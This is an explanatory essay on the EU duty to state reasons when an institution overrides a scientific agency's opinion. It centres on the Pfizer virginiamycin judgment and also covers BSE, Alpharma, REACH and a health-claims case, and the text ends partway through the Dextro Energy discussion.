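# The EU duty to give reasons when overriding a scientific agency's opinion

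## Who gives the scientific opinion and who takes the decision

Before a company may sell a medicine, a pesticide, a food additive or a genetically modified crop in the European Union, a scientific body assesses the product and publishes its conclusion, called the scientific opinion. The opinion is favourable if the body finds no safety obstacle to approval, and negative if it finds one. A political institution, usually the European Commission, then takes the decision. The opinion is advisory, not binding, but EU administrative law requires the institution to explain why if it overrides the opinion, either by approving a product despite a negative opinion or by refusing one despite a favourable opinion. Since a 2002 judgment about an antibiotic that the drug company Pfizer sold for animal feed, that explanation must be at least as scientific as the opinion it rejects.

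### From application to decision

EU food law separates the scientists' work from the politicians' work most explicitly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), often called the General Food Law, defines risk assessment as a scientific process of four steps. Assessors determine whether a substance can do harm (hazard identification), what harm it does and at what dose (hazard characterisation), how much of it people take in (exposure assessment), and how likely and serious the resulting harm is (risk characterisation). Risk management is a distinct process in which risk managers weigh the policy options, consult interested parties, consider the risk assessment together with "other legitimate factors", and choose controls if needed. The regulation's preamble names societal, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental factors, and the feasibility of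 controls.

The authorisation of Comirnaty, the Covid-19 vaccine that the German company BioNTech developed with Pfizer, involved both risk assessment and risk management. In 2020, BioNTech submitted its data to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose committee on human medicines assessed the risk by examining how well the vaccine protected people, what side effects appeared and how far the trial results could support a conclusion. Deciding how much evidence to wait for while people were dying was risk management. According to Donati (2021), in *The precautionary principle and the authorisation of Covid-19 vaccines under EU law*, the Commission and the member states made that decision by agreeing to use the conditional marketing authorisation, a procedure that accepts less comprehensive clinical data than usual and relies on checks after approval to make up for the gap. On 21 December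 2020, nine months after the World Health Organization declared the pandemic, the EMA committee recommended approval and the Commission authorised the vaccine the same day.

Scientific advice and decision-making are harder to separate for medicines than for food. A conditional authorisation depends on findings by EMA's committee, which must judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and this is partly a value judgement. Legally, the committee still only makes a recommendation, and the Commission is responsible for the decision.

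### The BSE crisis and the agencies

The present division of labour owes much to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which British vets first detected in 1986. The disease destroys the brains of cattle after an incubation period of several years, and it probably came from feed containing the remains of sheep with a related disease. On 20 March 1996 the committee advising the British government reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, in people under 42. The committee had no direct evidence of a link to BSE, but it said exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation.

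On 22 March the Scientific Veterinary Committee, a body of experts attached to the Commission, concluded that the available data did not prove that BSE could pass to humans. It recommended limited precautions, chiefly the deboning of carcasses from cattle over 30 months old in approved plants, action on meat and bone meal in animal feed, and strict separation of spinal cord from meat. One member added a note that the evidence on muscle meat came from nine cattle, and that nobody could be confident on that basis that the meat was safe. On 27 March the Commission prohibited the United Kingdom from exporting live cattle, semen, embryos, beef and a long list of cattle products to any country.

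The Commission had gone well beyond its scientists' advice, and the United Kingdom sued. It argued, among other things, that the committee had already found no risk of transmission through semen. The Commission replied that it had lacked a recent opinion, and it lifted that part of the ban once it had one. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban as a whole in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998).

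The crisis also discredited the way the EU organised its advice. A European Parliament inquiry found that so many British scientists and officials sat on the Scientific Veterinary Committee that it tended to reflect thinking inside the British agriculture ministry. National and European experts then contradicted each other in public. *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation* gives the example of the 2001 judgment in *Commission v France*, where France had kept out British beef on the advice of its own food safety agency after the Commission's scientists had accepted its return. In a contamination scandal in Belgium, the authorities responded slowly and could not trace the suspect food because records were too poor, according to the University of Reading's guide to EU food law. The Commission published a White Paper on Food Safety in 2000, and the General Food Law followed two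 years later.

That law created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and moved the food-related work of the Commission's scientific committees into it. The European Parliament and Council said that the old system could no longer keep up with the demands on it and that public confidence required assessments from an independent source. EFSA recruits the scientists on its panels through open applications, and no seat on its management board is reserved for a particular country. The Commission, the Parliament and the member states can all ask it for an opinion. EFSA may also communicate with the public on its own initiative, while the Commission is responsible for explaining what it decides to do about a risk.

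The Council had already set up EMA under a 1993 regulation, and the General Food Law did not change its powers. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which opened in 2007, covers industrial chemicals. It has one committee for risk and another for socio-economic analysis, so some of the weighing of costs that food law assigns to the risk manager begins inside the agency. According to the European Commission, representatives of stakeholder organisations regularly observe ECHA's committee meetings.

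On the political side, the Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, pass the laws that set the conditions for approval. The Commission applies those laws to individual products. It drafts a decision, and a committee of officials from the member states votes on the draft, under a system known as comitology. These committees are easily confused with the scientific ones because their names are similar. For example, the Standing Veterinary Committee consisted of government representatives, while the Scientific Veterinary Committee consisted of experts. The General Food Law later merged the Standing Veterinary Committee with others into a single committee for the food chain and animal health. The Parliament has no vote on individual products. It can pass a resolution objecting to a draft, which the Commission may disregard, and it can remove the whole Commission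 by a vote of censure. In some older procedures, the Council itself took the decision on a product.

### Why an opinion does not bind

Under Article 6 of the General Food Law, risk managers must "take into account" EFSA's opinions, alongside other legitimate factors and, where its conditions apply, the precautionary principle. They must therefore consider an opinion but may reach a different result. The justification is democratic, as the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, explained in the Pfizer case, which Segnana (2002) discusses in *The Precautionary Principle*. The court reasoned that the Commission exercises public authority under the political control of the Parliament, whereas the members of a scientific committee have no democratic mandate or political responsibility. In its words, "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority."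 Segnana agrees, arguing that when the science is uncertain, scientists should not decide whether society should accept a risk.

It is less clear that practice follows the theory. Weimer and Pisani (2016), in *Expertise as Justification*, a study of how the EU authorises genetically modified organisms, note that EU decision-makers still defend their decisions almost entirely in scientific terms, although hardly anyone now believes science alone can legitimate them. They trace this to two rival ideas of what the administration is for. On the "control" model, EFSA delivers the facts and the Commission applies the legislature's commands to them, leaving little room for politics. On the "deliberative" model, EFSA's advice is one contribution to a joint process, and the Commission may depart from it, on ethical or socio-economic grounds among others, if it gives reasons. Weimer and Pisani are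 satisfied with neither, because the control model can become a fiction in a system as complicated as the EU's and the deliberative model invites arbitrary use of discretion.

*The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions* (Allegra, 2026) treats the conflict between scientific authority and democratic accountability as a fundamental tension in EU scientific advice. Paskalev (2012) argues that governments adopt science-based regulation to discipline unelected regulators, but that in practice it makes those regulators defer to "obscure and even less legitimate scientific bodies". A duty to give reasons for an override may well increase this deference. If an official can follow an opinion in a paragraph but needs pages of scientific argument to depart from it, the official has a strong incentive to follow it.

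### The duty to state reasons

Every binding EU act must state its reasons, whether or not a scientific opinion preceded it. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on the right to good administration, obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. Judgments from the 1990s cite the treaty rule by its old number, Article 190.

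The courts say the duty serves two purposes. It lets people affected by a decision see why the institution took it, and so judge whether to challenge it, and it lets the court review the decision. How much the institution has to write depends on the circumstances. In the BSE case, the United Kingdom complained that the Commission had never explained why the earlier safety measures were inadequate. The European Court of Justice rejected the complaint. It held that a statement of reasons need not cover every relevant point of fact and law, and that its precision must be weighed against the time and technical means available. The Commission had mentioned that Britain, the country with the most experience of the disease, had just tightened its own rules, and the Court accepted this as enough in an emergency. A court is unlikely to accept so brief an explanation from an institution that has had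 an agency's opinion for months.

The European Court of Justice had been much stricter in *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), a dispute over an electron microscope. Between 1979 and 1981 the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese model for research in chemistry, biology and geology. Scientific instruments were exempt from customs duty unless a manufacturer in the Community made an instrument of equivalent scientific value. The German customs office first let the microscope in free, but in 1982 it demanded DM 31,110 in duty plus import turnover tax. The office referred the matter to the Commission, which consulted a group of experts and decided that a Philips instrument was equivalent.

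The court accepted that the Commission needed freedom of judgement on such a technical question, but concluded that this freedom made the procedural guarantees even more important. These include a duty to examine carefully and impartially everything relevant to the case, a hearing for the person affected, and an adequate statement of reasons. Unless the institution respects them, a court cannot check whether the factual and legal conditions for using its judgement were met.

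The Commission had breached all three duties. Nothing showed that the experts knew the relevant sciences or had taken advice from people who did. The university had no chance to put its case to them, though it knew best what it needed the microscope for. The Commission's reasons repeated the wording of one of its earlier decisions, so the university could not tell whether the Commission had made a mistake. The court declared the decision on the microscope invalid.

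The case matters for overrides because the Commission had followed its experts. It admitted that it always did, since it had no other source of information. An institution therefore cannot protect itself simply by agreeing with the advice. It must also make sure that the advisers are competent and that the reasons fit the case in hand. This partly answers Paskalev, although copying out a sound opinion remains much easier than refuting one.

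### Refusing against a favourable opinion, approving against a negative one

Under the precautionary principle, as stated in the BSE judgment, institutions may take protective measures when the existence or extent of a risk to human health is uncertain, without waiting until its reality and seriousness become fully apparent. Article 7 of the General Food Law allows such measures only if an assessment of the available information has identified a possibility of harmful effects and scientific uncertainty persists. The measures must be provisional and proportionate, restrict trade no more than the chosen level of protection requires, and be reviewed within a reasonable time. Segnana reports from the 2002 judgments that conjecture is not enough to justify them.

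The principle therefore helps an institution that overrides a favourable opinion, but not one that overrides an unfavourable opinion. If the Commission had refused Comirnaty in December 2020 after EMA's committee had recommended it, the Commission could at least have tried to argue that some doubt about the vaccine justified waiting. The Council did something similar with virginiamycin, the antibiotic in the Pfizer case, which farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Denmark feared that bacteria would become resistant to it and to related drugs for humans. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and found that the Danish data did not justify a ban. In December 1998 the Council withdrew the authorisation anyway, as a precaution.

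Suppose that EMA's committee had found the vaccine too dangerous and the Commission had approved it. The precautionary principle would not support the approval and would, if anything, count against it, because the principle authorises protective measures. In food law, Article 14 also prohibits the sale of unsafe food. The institution has to show that the scientists overestimated the danger, that conditions on use will reduce it to an acceptable level, or that the particular law lets other considerations outweigh it.

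Who has reason to object also depends on whether the institution refuses or approves the product. A refusal hurts a company that has invested in the product and can afford lawyers, such as Pfizer, which was the world's only producer of virginiamycin. When an institution approves a product against a negative opinion, the company gets what it asked for, and the risk falls on wildlife or on consumers and farm workers, few of whom will ever read the statement of reasons.

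## What the Pfizer ruling requires of an institution that disregards an opinion

The 2002 rule came out of a dispute about virginiamycin, a feed antibiotic that only Pfizer made. The Court of First Instance set out the events in its judgment, published in Spanish as *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (Tribunal de Primera Instancia, 2002). Farmers had added small doses of virginiamycin to animal feed for more than thirty years, and it had no other use. But doctors used other drugs from the same family, the streptogramins. French doctors had prescribed one of them, pristinamycin, for thirty years. Another, Synercid, was new and was approved in the United States but not yet in the EU.

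Neither drug was widely used, but hospitals might come to need them. *Enterococcus faecium* and *Staphylococcus aureus*, two bacteria that can cause dangerous infections in hospital patients, were becoming more resistant to vancomycin, the main treatment, and a streptogramin could be the last drug that worked. Bacteria that resist one antibiotic may also resist others in its family (cross-resistance). If using virginiamycin on farms led to resistant bacteria and the resistance then spread to people, the hospital drugs could stop working. Pfizer and the Council agreed that nobody had yet proved this for streptogramins.

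### From the Danish ban to the Council's ban

EU feed law let a member state suspend an authorised additive on its own territory if new information, or a reassessment of existing information, pointed to a danger to human health. The state then had to give its reasons to the Commission and the other member states. Denmark used this safeguard clause on 15 January 1998 and banned virginiamycin in feed from the following day. It relied on the Danish State Veterinary Laboratory, which reported many signs that feeding virginiamycin to pigs and broiler chickens favoured resistant strains of *E. faecium*. The laboratory noted that researchers had found satA, a gene that makes bacteria resistant to streptogramins, in bacteria from animals and in bacteria that had infected hospital patients in France. It thought resistant bacteria could very likely pass from animals to people. It admitted that there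 was no serious risk at the time because Danish doctors did not treat patients with streptogramins, but said they might do so later.

Pfizer answered on 31 March that the existing data, including the Danish studies, were too poor for a detailed risk assessment, and that newer samples from human patients contradicted the theory. The next day the laboratory sent a fuller report with ten conclusions. The Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), the Commission's expert advisers on feed, examined the report at the Commission's request and gave an opinion on 10 July 1998.

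SCAN commented on each of the ten conclusions and was not persuaded. It found no new evidence that resistance passed from animal bacteria to bacteria in the human gut. It shared the worry about resistant hospital infections but thought the Danish data did not justify urgent measures. Danish monitoring had found no cases of vancomycin-resistant *E. faecium*, and the country had one of the lowest rates of drug-resistant *S. aureus* in Europe and North America, so its doctors had no reason to start using streptogramins soon. SCAN concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark.

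The committee agreed that a reservoir of resistance genes in farm animals was a concern, but it said nobody could assess the risk fully without figures on how much resistance passes from livestock to people. It noted that in France and the United States, where farmers and doctors both used streptogramins, the farm use had not affected pristinamycin. It was firmly convinced that any future risk would not materialise during the full assessment, and very probably not for some years afterwards.

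Less than a week later, the Danish member of the Standing Committee for Feedingstuffs, where member state officials voted on the Commission's drafts, told his colleagues about a new experiment. B. Jacobsen and colleagues reported that the satA gene had moved between strains of *E. faecium* in the gut of live laboratory rats. Denmark argued that this supported the theory of transfer from animals to people under natural conditions. The experiment was relevant to the gap that SCAN had identified, although it could not show how often resistance passes from farms to people. In October Denmark asked the Commission and SCAN to reconsider the matter. SCAN dealt with the request in one sentence of the minutes of its 5 November meeting, stating that it had examined the document and found no new information in it. It approved those minutes only on 25 January 1999.

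On 17 December 1998 the Council adopted Regulation 2821/98, which withdrew the authorisation of four feed antibiotics, including virginiamycin. The ban applied from 1 January 1999, with a transition until 30 June in countries that had not already banned the antibiotic in question. The regulation also required the Commission to reconsider the ban before the end of 2000 in light of new research. Pfizer sued in January 1999. The court's president refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, and the court gave judgment on 11 September 2002.

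### The test in paragraph 199

Pfizer accepted that SCAN's opinion did not bind the Council. Two industry federations supporting Pfizer argued that it was binding, citing the earlier judgment in *Lilly Industries v Commission*. The court distinguished that case because the rules there required the scientific committee to be consulted before any proposal could be made. SCAN was an advisory body whose task was to analyse the relevant facts and give the institution the knowledge it needed for an informed decision (paragraphs 196, 197 and 202).

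Under paragraph 198, before an institution disagrees with the experts, it must put the right factual questions to them and judge how much weight their answer deserves by checking whether the reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant. The relevance of SCAN's answer was clearly limited, because its main conclusion concerned Denmark, a country with few resistant infections and no use for streptogramins, whereas the Council was legislating for every member state, including France, where doctors prescribed them.

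Paragraph 199, as Segnana quotes it in English, requires an institution that disregards an opinion to explain why and to give "specific reasons" for its findings "by comparison with those made in the opinion". Those reasons must have a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion".

An institution's reasons for disregarding an opinion must be specific to the substance in question, so a general appeal to prudence is not enough. The Council could not simply have mentioned SCAN's opinion and declared that health came first. It had to address the evidence about virginiamycin, such as the satA gene, the resistant bacteria in farm animals and the importance of streptogramins to hospitals.

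Because the decision is compared with the opinion, the institution must address the scientists' findings and make clear to a reader of both texts where it disagrees. SCAN had said there was no new evidence of transfer, that Danish patients faced no immediate risk, that French experience was reassuring and that there was time to wait for better figures. An adequate reply would deal with each of these points. The Council might have answered the one about France, for example, by observing that doctors had used pristinamycin too little for its record to prove much.

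The institution must also explain why it disregards the opinion, because it and the agency may read the evidence differently, or read it the same way but differ on how much risk to accept. Much of the disagreement over virginiamycin was about how much risk to accept. SCAN wanted figures before it would attempt a full assessment. The Commission thought the available evidence already showed a risk, and the Council agreed and preferred not to endanger the effectiveness of human medicines.

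The court added in paragraph 203 that, because the measure was meant to protect health, the institution's reasons for departing from SCAN had to rest on that aim alone. Pfizer alleged that the institutions had acted because of a deadline and had yielded to alarm in the media. Sweden had joined the EU on terms that let it keep its stricter national rules on feed antibiotics until 31 December 1998, and the institutions had to decide by then on its request for an EU-wide change. The court accepted that the deadline might have given the institutions an extra reason to act, but found no evidence that either the deadline or the press had been the real reason for the measure (paragraphs 206 and 207).

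The most demanding requirement is that the institution's reasons match the scientific level of the opinion, and the court did not say how to measure that level. The institution can base its reasons on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence whose probative value is at least equal to that of the opinion. If it rejects only part of the opinion, it can also rely on the scientific reasoning it does not dispute. It has no general duty to commission a second opinion, though the court thought one could be useful (paragraph 208).

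For virginiamycin, the Council needed evidence equal to the opinion of a specialist committee that had examined the Danish laboratory's conclusions one by one. Newspaper reports or a minister's conviction that farm antibiotics were dangerous would not have been enough. The court described good scientific advice as excellent, independent and transparent (paragraph 159), and those qualities are the best available guide to what counts as equal evidence. Published experiments and reports by expert bodies could qualify. The Council had several such reports, including one from a World Health Organization meeting in Berlin in 1997 and one from the Dutch Health Council in August 1998. Many of these bodies had recommended ending the use of antibiotics as growth promoters, either at once or gradually, and several singled out those that doctors used or that caused cross-resistance to human medicines.

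### How the Council passed

At the hearing, the Council's representatives argued that SCAN advised only the Commission and that its opinion could not influence the Council's position. The court rejected this argument in paragraph 195 because the Council had not asked for its own scientific assessment and had endorsed a Commission proposal that rested mainly on SCAN's opinion. The Commission's assessment therefore bound the Council too. Otherwise, an institution could avoid the duty to give reasons by letting another institution collect the advice.

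The written reasons were better than the oral argument. In the preamble to the regulation, the Council reported SCAN's conclusion about Denmark and explained why it was acting anyway. Pfizer complained that the summary distorted the opinion, so the court compared the two texts passage by passage and found that recital 15 stated SCAN's two central findings correctly. In recital 16, the Council had written that SCAN recognised a "potential risk" to people from resistance genes in animals. SCAN had confirmed only a hazard, meaning the possibility of harm, and had said that the data did not allow a complete assessment of the risk. The court still accepted the wording, because the preamble as a whole showed that the Council meant only that SCAN had not ruled out a link, and the Council set out its own evidence for a risk separately (paragraphs 220 and 221).

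The court treated the evidence on the satA gene in the same way. SCAN had noted that only a minority of the animal strains carried the gene, but a much larger share of the resistant human samples did. If people were acquiring resistance from animals through this gene, one would expect a closer match. SCAN suggested several explanations, including the small number of samples and the possibility that low doses on farms favour an inborn kind of resistance that spreads less easily. The court concluded that SCAN preferred other explanations but had not excluded transfer (paragraph 224). That was enough for the Council, which needed only a documented possibility of transfer, not proof that it was the most probable explanation.

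The Court of First Instance concluded that the Council had relied above all on parts of SCAN's own analysis while declining to follow SCAN's conclusion (paragraphs 194 and 209). The court therefore did not have to decide whether an independent body of evidence was as good as SCAN's, and the well-known requirement of an equal scientific level had little effect on the outcome. The court stated the test in full but decided the point on the easier ground that an institution may use the parts of an opinion it accepts. A lawyer can cite *Pfizer* for the standard, but *Pfizer* gives little guidance on how much evidence would satisfy it if an institution rejected an opinion entirely.

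### The experiment on rats

The Council had also relied on the rat experiment, which SCAN had dismissed. If SCAN's sentence of 5 November counted as a scientific opinion, the Council had overridden two opinions and would have needed to explain why the experiment was important after all.

According to Segnana, the court refused to treat the sentence as an opinion because SCAN had not adopted it under its rules of procedure and had given no reasons that would help the institutions form a view. An adviser who wants an institution to answer its findings must therefore explain them. This is fair, because the Council could hardly have compared its reasoning with reasons SCAN never gave.

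The Council and the Commission argued that the Standing Committee's discussion of the experiment could stand in for scientific advice. The court also rejected this argument, because the Standing Committee was not an independent scientific body and did not publish its analysis of scientific material. This may be the most practical ruling in the judgment for officials who draft decisions. They cannot replace a missing expert committee opinion with the minutes of a meeting of government representatives, even if some of them are scientists.

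By the court's reasoning, nobody had given the institutions proper advice on the experiment. The court held that, when the facts are especially complex, institutions may withdraw an authorisation without an opinion from the competent EU committee only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. It found such circumstances here, reasoning that the institutions already had SCAN's opinion of July, the scientific material from Denmark and Pfizer's comments, and so knew enough to take the experiment into account.

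This part of the judgment is hard to defend as an application of a strict rule. Almost any dispute over an authorised product would probably involve an earlier opinion, a file of studies and a company's objections. If these make the circumstances exceptional, an institution will seldom fail the test. A better justification might be that the experiment was a narrow addition to a question SCAN had already examined, so the Council could place it within an existing assessment. That justification would not cover a new study raising a different danger, such as an allergy in farm workers.

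### Why the evidence was sufficient

The court still had to decide whether the evidence could support a ban. It checked only for manifest error, meaning a plain mistake or a clear excess of discretion, and did not choose between the two scientific camps. Under paragraph 165, the institutions had to show that they had carried out as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, and that it gave them an objective scientific basis for finding a risk. They did not have to prove that virginiamycin harmed anyone. A ban could not rest on conjecture. Nor could it rest on a demand for zero risk, since no one can prove that an additive is perfectly safe (paragraphs 143 to 145).

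Segnana reports that the court cited three scientific studies the institutions had relied on to link virginiamycin in feed to resistance in people. Pfizer objected that the studies were not conclusive, but the court answered that the institutions did not have to wait for more research, because the purpose of precaution is to act before harm occurs. Pfizer also argued that Danish hospitals had dealt successfully with the infections concerned, that new antibiotics could replace streptogramins, and that the resistant bacteria endangered only patients whose immune systems were already defective. The court replied that the problem was worldwide and the assessment had to cover the whole Community, that doctors benefit from a choice of several antibiotics, and that protecting especially vulnerable patients was a legitimate aim. It gave particular weight to how nearly impossible resistance is to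 reverse once it has spread.

These replies explain how the Council could disagree with SCAN without contradicting most of its facts. SCAN looked mainly at what might happen in Denmark over the next few years. The Council was concerned with all member states and with a loss that might be permanent. It was entitled to give the long term more weight.

### Bacitracin zinc and the missing opinion

The same regulation banned bacitracin zinc, an antibiotic made by the American company Alpharma. The Court of First Instance dismissed Alpharma's action in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), on the same day as its *Pfizer* ruling. Unlike in *Pfizer*, SCAN had never given an opinion on the substance as a risk to human medicine. Sweden had raised bacitracin zinc as part of its own request, and the EU's Scientific Steering Committee had set up a working group on antibiotic resistance,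 but the Council imposed the ban six months before the group planned to report in the middle of 1999.

The Council therefore had no finding to compare with its own, and the test in paragraph 199 of *Pfizer* could not apply in the ordinary way. On its own, this would give institutions a perverse reason not to ask for advice, since only those that consulted their experts would have to answer them. The Court of First Instance closed this gap, at least in principle, by applying the rule about exceptional circumstances to bacitracin zinc as well (paragraphs 209 and 213). The duty to explain an override thus depends on a prior duty to obtain an opinion.

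In practice the Council again benefited from the exception. The court accepted that the Council could rely on SCAN's opinions about the other antibiotics in the regulation, together with reliable reports by international, European and national bodies on resistance in general. It found no manifest error in the conclusion that bacitracin zinc was a risk to human health (paragraph 313). Segnana describes the court's approach as lenient, which seems right, since general reports on antibiotic resistance provide less evidence about a particular substance than an opinion on that substance would. The reports were more persuasive than usual because the institutions had found the same mechanism, transfer of resistance from animals to people, in the other antibiotics. They would be much weaker support for banning a product whose risk arose through a different mechanism.

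The *Alpharma* judgment also made written reasons more important to the company affected. The court held that the right to a hearing in an individual administrative procedure does not apply when an institution makes a general rule, even if the rule affects one company directly and individually (paragraph 388). The Technical University of Munich had won its case over the microscope partly because it had not been given a hearing. Pfizer did send comments and meet Commission officials before the ban, but a company in its position had no right to insist on this. The published reasons may therefore be such a company's only reliable account of why its product was banned.

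### Scientific legitimacy and political responsibility

In both judgments the court let the institutions decide what level of risk was acceptable. It justified this in *Pfizer* by distinguishing two tasks (paragraphs 149 to 157). Experts determine how likely a product is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. The institutions determine how much risk society should accept, considering factors such as the severity of the harm and whether it is reversible. The court treated both tasks as part of risk assessment, whereas the General Food Law, adopted earlier in 2002, assigns the weighing of policy options to risk management.

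Knowing the probability of harm does not settle whether to accept the risk. SCAN could establish that resistance had not yet reached Danish patients, but its expertise did not qualify it to decide what risk of losing a last-resort antibiotic was acceptable in return for cheaper pork. The court's remark about scientific legitimacy (paragraph 201) applies here, because a choice made for everybody belongs to an institution that answers to the Parliament. Weimer and Pisani read the passage as a careful attempt to preserve political discretion under scientific uncertainty while keeping it bound by law.

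The argument is convincing, but only for disagreements about how much risk to accept. If the Council had said that SCAN was wrong about the biology, such as whether a gene moves between bacteria, it would have needed a better scientific case, and its democratic legitimacy would not have helped. The requirement of an equal scientific level makes most sense in such disputes, since it prevents an institution from using its political authority to settle a factual question.

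Real opinions often mix scientific findings with policy judgements. SCAN's finding that there was no new evidence of transfer was scientific. Its statement that the Danish data did not justify urgent measures was partly a policy judgement, because it depends on how much evidence one wants before acting. The Council had to give scientific reasons for rejecting SCAN's finding on the evidence, but it was entitled to its own view on urgency. It helps to separate the two before drafting an override.

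### Does the ruling leave politicians too free?

The outcome is open to criticism because the Council won despite rejecting the main conclusion of the only expert committee that had assessed virginiamycin for the EU, relying on an experiment that the committee had dismissed, and acting two weeks before a political deadline. According to an abstract published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including the claim that the Council had failed in its duty to state reasons. The court checked that the reasoning was coherent and matched the documents, but declined to say whether the science was right.

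Careful scientists state the limits of their evidence, and an institution can then quote those limits against them. SCAN's admission that it could not fully assess the risk became part of the Council's case for a ban. A more dogmatic committee would have been harder to override. Advisers who notice this may be tempted to overstate their confidence, which would make their opinions worse.

Segnana defends the ruling, arguing that it ties every decision to scientific data that others can verify, whether or not the institution follows its advisers. He thinks the court was clearly worried about abuse, and that its conditions make even a precautionary decision reviewable to some extent. The Pfizer judgment partly supports him. The judges compared the preamble with the opinion, refused to treat a committee of officials as a scientific one, and rejected the Council's claim that it could ignore SCAN.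 A ban with no evidence behind it would have failed, and a ban whose preamble materially misreported the opinion probably would have too.

Verifiable data do little to restrain an institution once there is some respectable evidence of danger and the dispute is about how cautious to be. The court then allowed the Council almost complete freedom, and it is difficult to see how it could have done otherwise without choosing the level of protection itself or leaving that choice to SCAN. The ruling sets a minimum standard that can stop a baseless or badly explained override but cannot ensure that the institution makes the wiser choice.

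This assessment depends heavily on whether the institution is removing a product or approving one. The Council was removing a product that its advisers thought posed no immediate danger, and the precautionary principle allowed it to act on incomplete evidence. Doubt counted in its favour at every stage: SCAN had not excluded transfer, the experiments were suggestive, and the harm might be permanent. Paragraph 199 contains no exception for approvals against a negative opinion, where doubt would count against the institution, but *Pfizer* did not involve such an approval. A similar case arose later, when the Commission approved the insecticide cypermethrin although EFSA had found unacceptable risks.

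## Choosing the ground for an override and writing the reasons

The courts developed the Pfizer test, which applies across sectors. Laws on particular products often add their own duty, usually in a single sentence requiring the Commission to explain why its draft differs from the agency's opinion.

| Products and provision | Who must explain | What they must explain | Where the explanation appears |
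|---|---|---|---|
| GMOs: Regulation 1829/2003, Articles 7 (food) and 19 (feed) | The Commission | Any difference between its draft decision and EFSA's opinion | With the draft it submits to the member states' committee |
| Medicines: Regulation 726/2004, Article 10 | The Commission | In detail, any difference between its draft decision and EMA's opinion | In a document attached to the draft |
| Chemicals: REACH, Article 73 | The Commission | In detail, why its draft restriction diverges from the original proposal or does not take ECHA's opinions into account | In an annex to the draft |
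| Food in general: Regulation 178/2002, Article 6 | The institution taking the decision, but only under the treaty's general duty; Article 6 has no clause on explaining differences | Why it decided as it did, including why it disregarded EFSA's opinion | In the preamble to the adopted act |

REACH, the EU's general chemicals regulation, requires a "detailed" explanation for overriding an opinion on a restriction (a ban or limit on a substance). The medicines clauses also require a "detailed" explanation, while the GMO clause requires only an explanation. The difference probably matters little, because the Pfizer test applies to all of them.

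In its guidance on medicines, the European Commission (2005) gave itself 15 calendar days after a complete EMA opinion to prepare a draft decision, and the amended text of Article 10 that EU Monitor reproduces keeps that limit. EMA may take up to 210 days over its assessment. Fifteen days is little time to build a case against the opinion, so an official who expects to disagree has to start before it arrives. The European Parliament and Council have adopted a new medicines regulation that repeals Regulation 726/2004. It shortens the assessment to 180 days and applies from December 2028, according to HealthStat.gr's *Δημοσιεύτηκε η νέα φαρμακευτική νομοθεσία στην Ευρώπη* (2026).

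### An explanation from the chemicals sector

Under REACH the Commission may have to give reasons even when it agrees with the agency, because the duty also applies when it departs from the original proposal. For example, Denmark proposed a ban on leather articles containing 3 mg/kg or more of chromium VI, which can cause an allergic skin reaction, if they came into direct and prolonged or repetitive contact with the skin. ECHA's two committees widened the proposed ban to cover any contact with the skin, because they thought this would be easier to enforce and would match the real risk better. The Commission adopted the wider rule but changed an exemption, and it explained why in its *Detailed explanation of the reasons for the differences* (2013).

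This annex has thirteen numbered paragraphs, which reproduce the wording of Denmark, the committees and the Commission in turn and then go through the changes. The socio-economic committee had wanted to exempt every article that sellers first put on the market within twelve months of the restriction's entry into force. The Commission exempted only second-hand articles that people were already using, because a ban would burden consumers who resell their belongings and would be hard to enforce. It dealt with the committee's worry about stock in shops and warehouses by delaying the whole restriction for twelve months.

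A reader can trace each change to whoever proposed it and find a reason for it. The weakest point is the statement that twelve months is enough to clear the stock, because the Commission gave no figures to support it. Omitting figures may be acceptable when the disagreement is about a transitional rule, but it would not be if the Commission were disputing how much chromium causes an allergy.

### Disputing the science or accepting it

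Before drafting, an official has to work out what the disagreement is about. Suppose EFSA has found a sweetener safe and the Commission wants to refuse it. If the official thinks EFSA underestimated how much of it children will eat, the Commission is disputing the science and needs evidence of the same standing as the opinion. The courts do not regard the Commission as able to carry out scientific assessments, so it has to get this evidence from other experts or go back to EFSA.

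If the official accepts everything EFSA found but thinks the sweetener will encourage people to eat more sweet food, the Commission has to explain its policy. It does not need competing scientific evidence, because it is not disputing EFSA's findings. The same applies if the Commission is simply less willing to accept a risk, as the Council was with virginiamycin.

Reasons for a refusal on policy grounds are easier to write, but such a refusal is not always lawful. In the preamble to *Regulation (EC) No. 1829/2003* (2003), the European Parliament and Council recognised that risk assessment alone cannot always provide everything needed for a decision on a GMO, and that other legitimate factors may count. The rules on medicines are much narrower. Decisions to authorise a medicine must rest exclusively on its quality, safety and efficacy, and the Court of First Instance held in *Artegodan v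 Commission* (2002) that the authorities may consider only the protection of public health. The Commission could not refuse an effective drug because it was expensive or unpopular. It would have to dispute EMA's findings or how EMA weighed the benefits against the risks.

### Dextro Energy and the glucose claims

Dextro Energy, a German company, sells tablets made almost entirely of glucose. Food companies in the EU need the Commission's authorisation to make a health claim on a label or in an advertisement, and in 2011 Dextro applied for five claims. One was that glucose contributes to normal energy-yielding metabolism, and another was that it contributes to normal muscle function. EFSA concluded that the evidence established a cause-and-effect link between eating glucose and normal energy metabolism. Lexgo's *EU court rejects glucose related health claims* reports that EFSA also found that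 the wording of the claims reflected the evidence.

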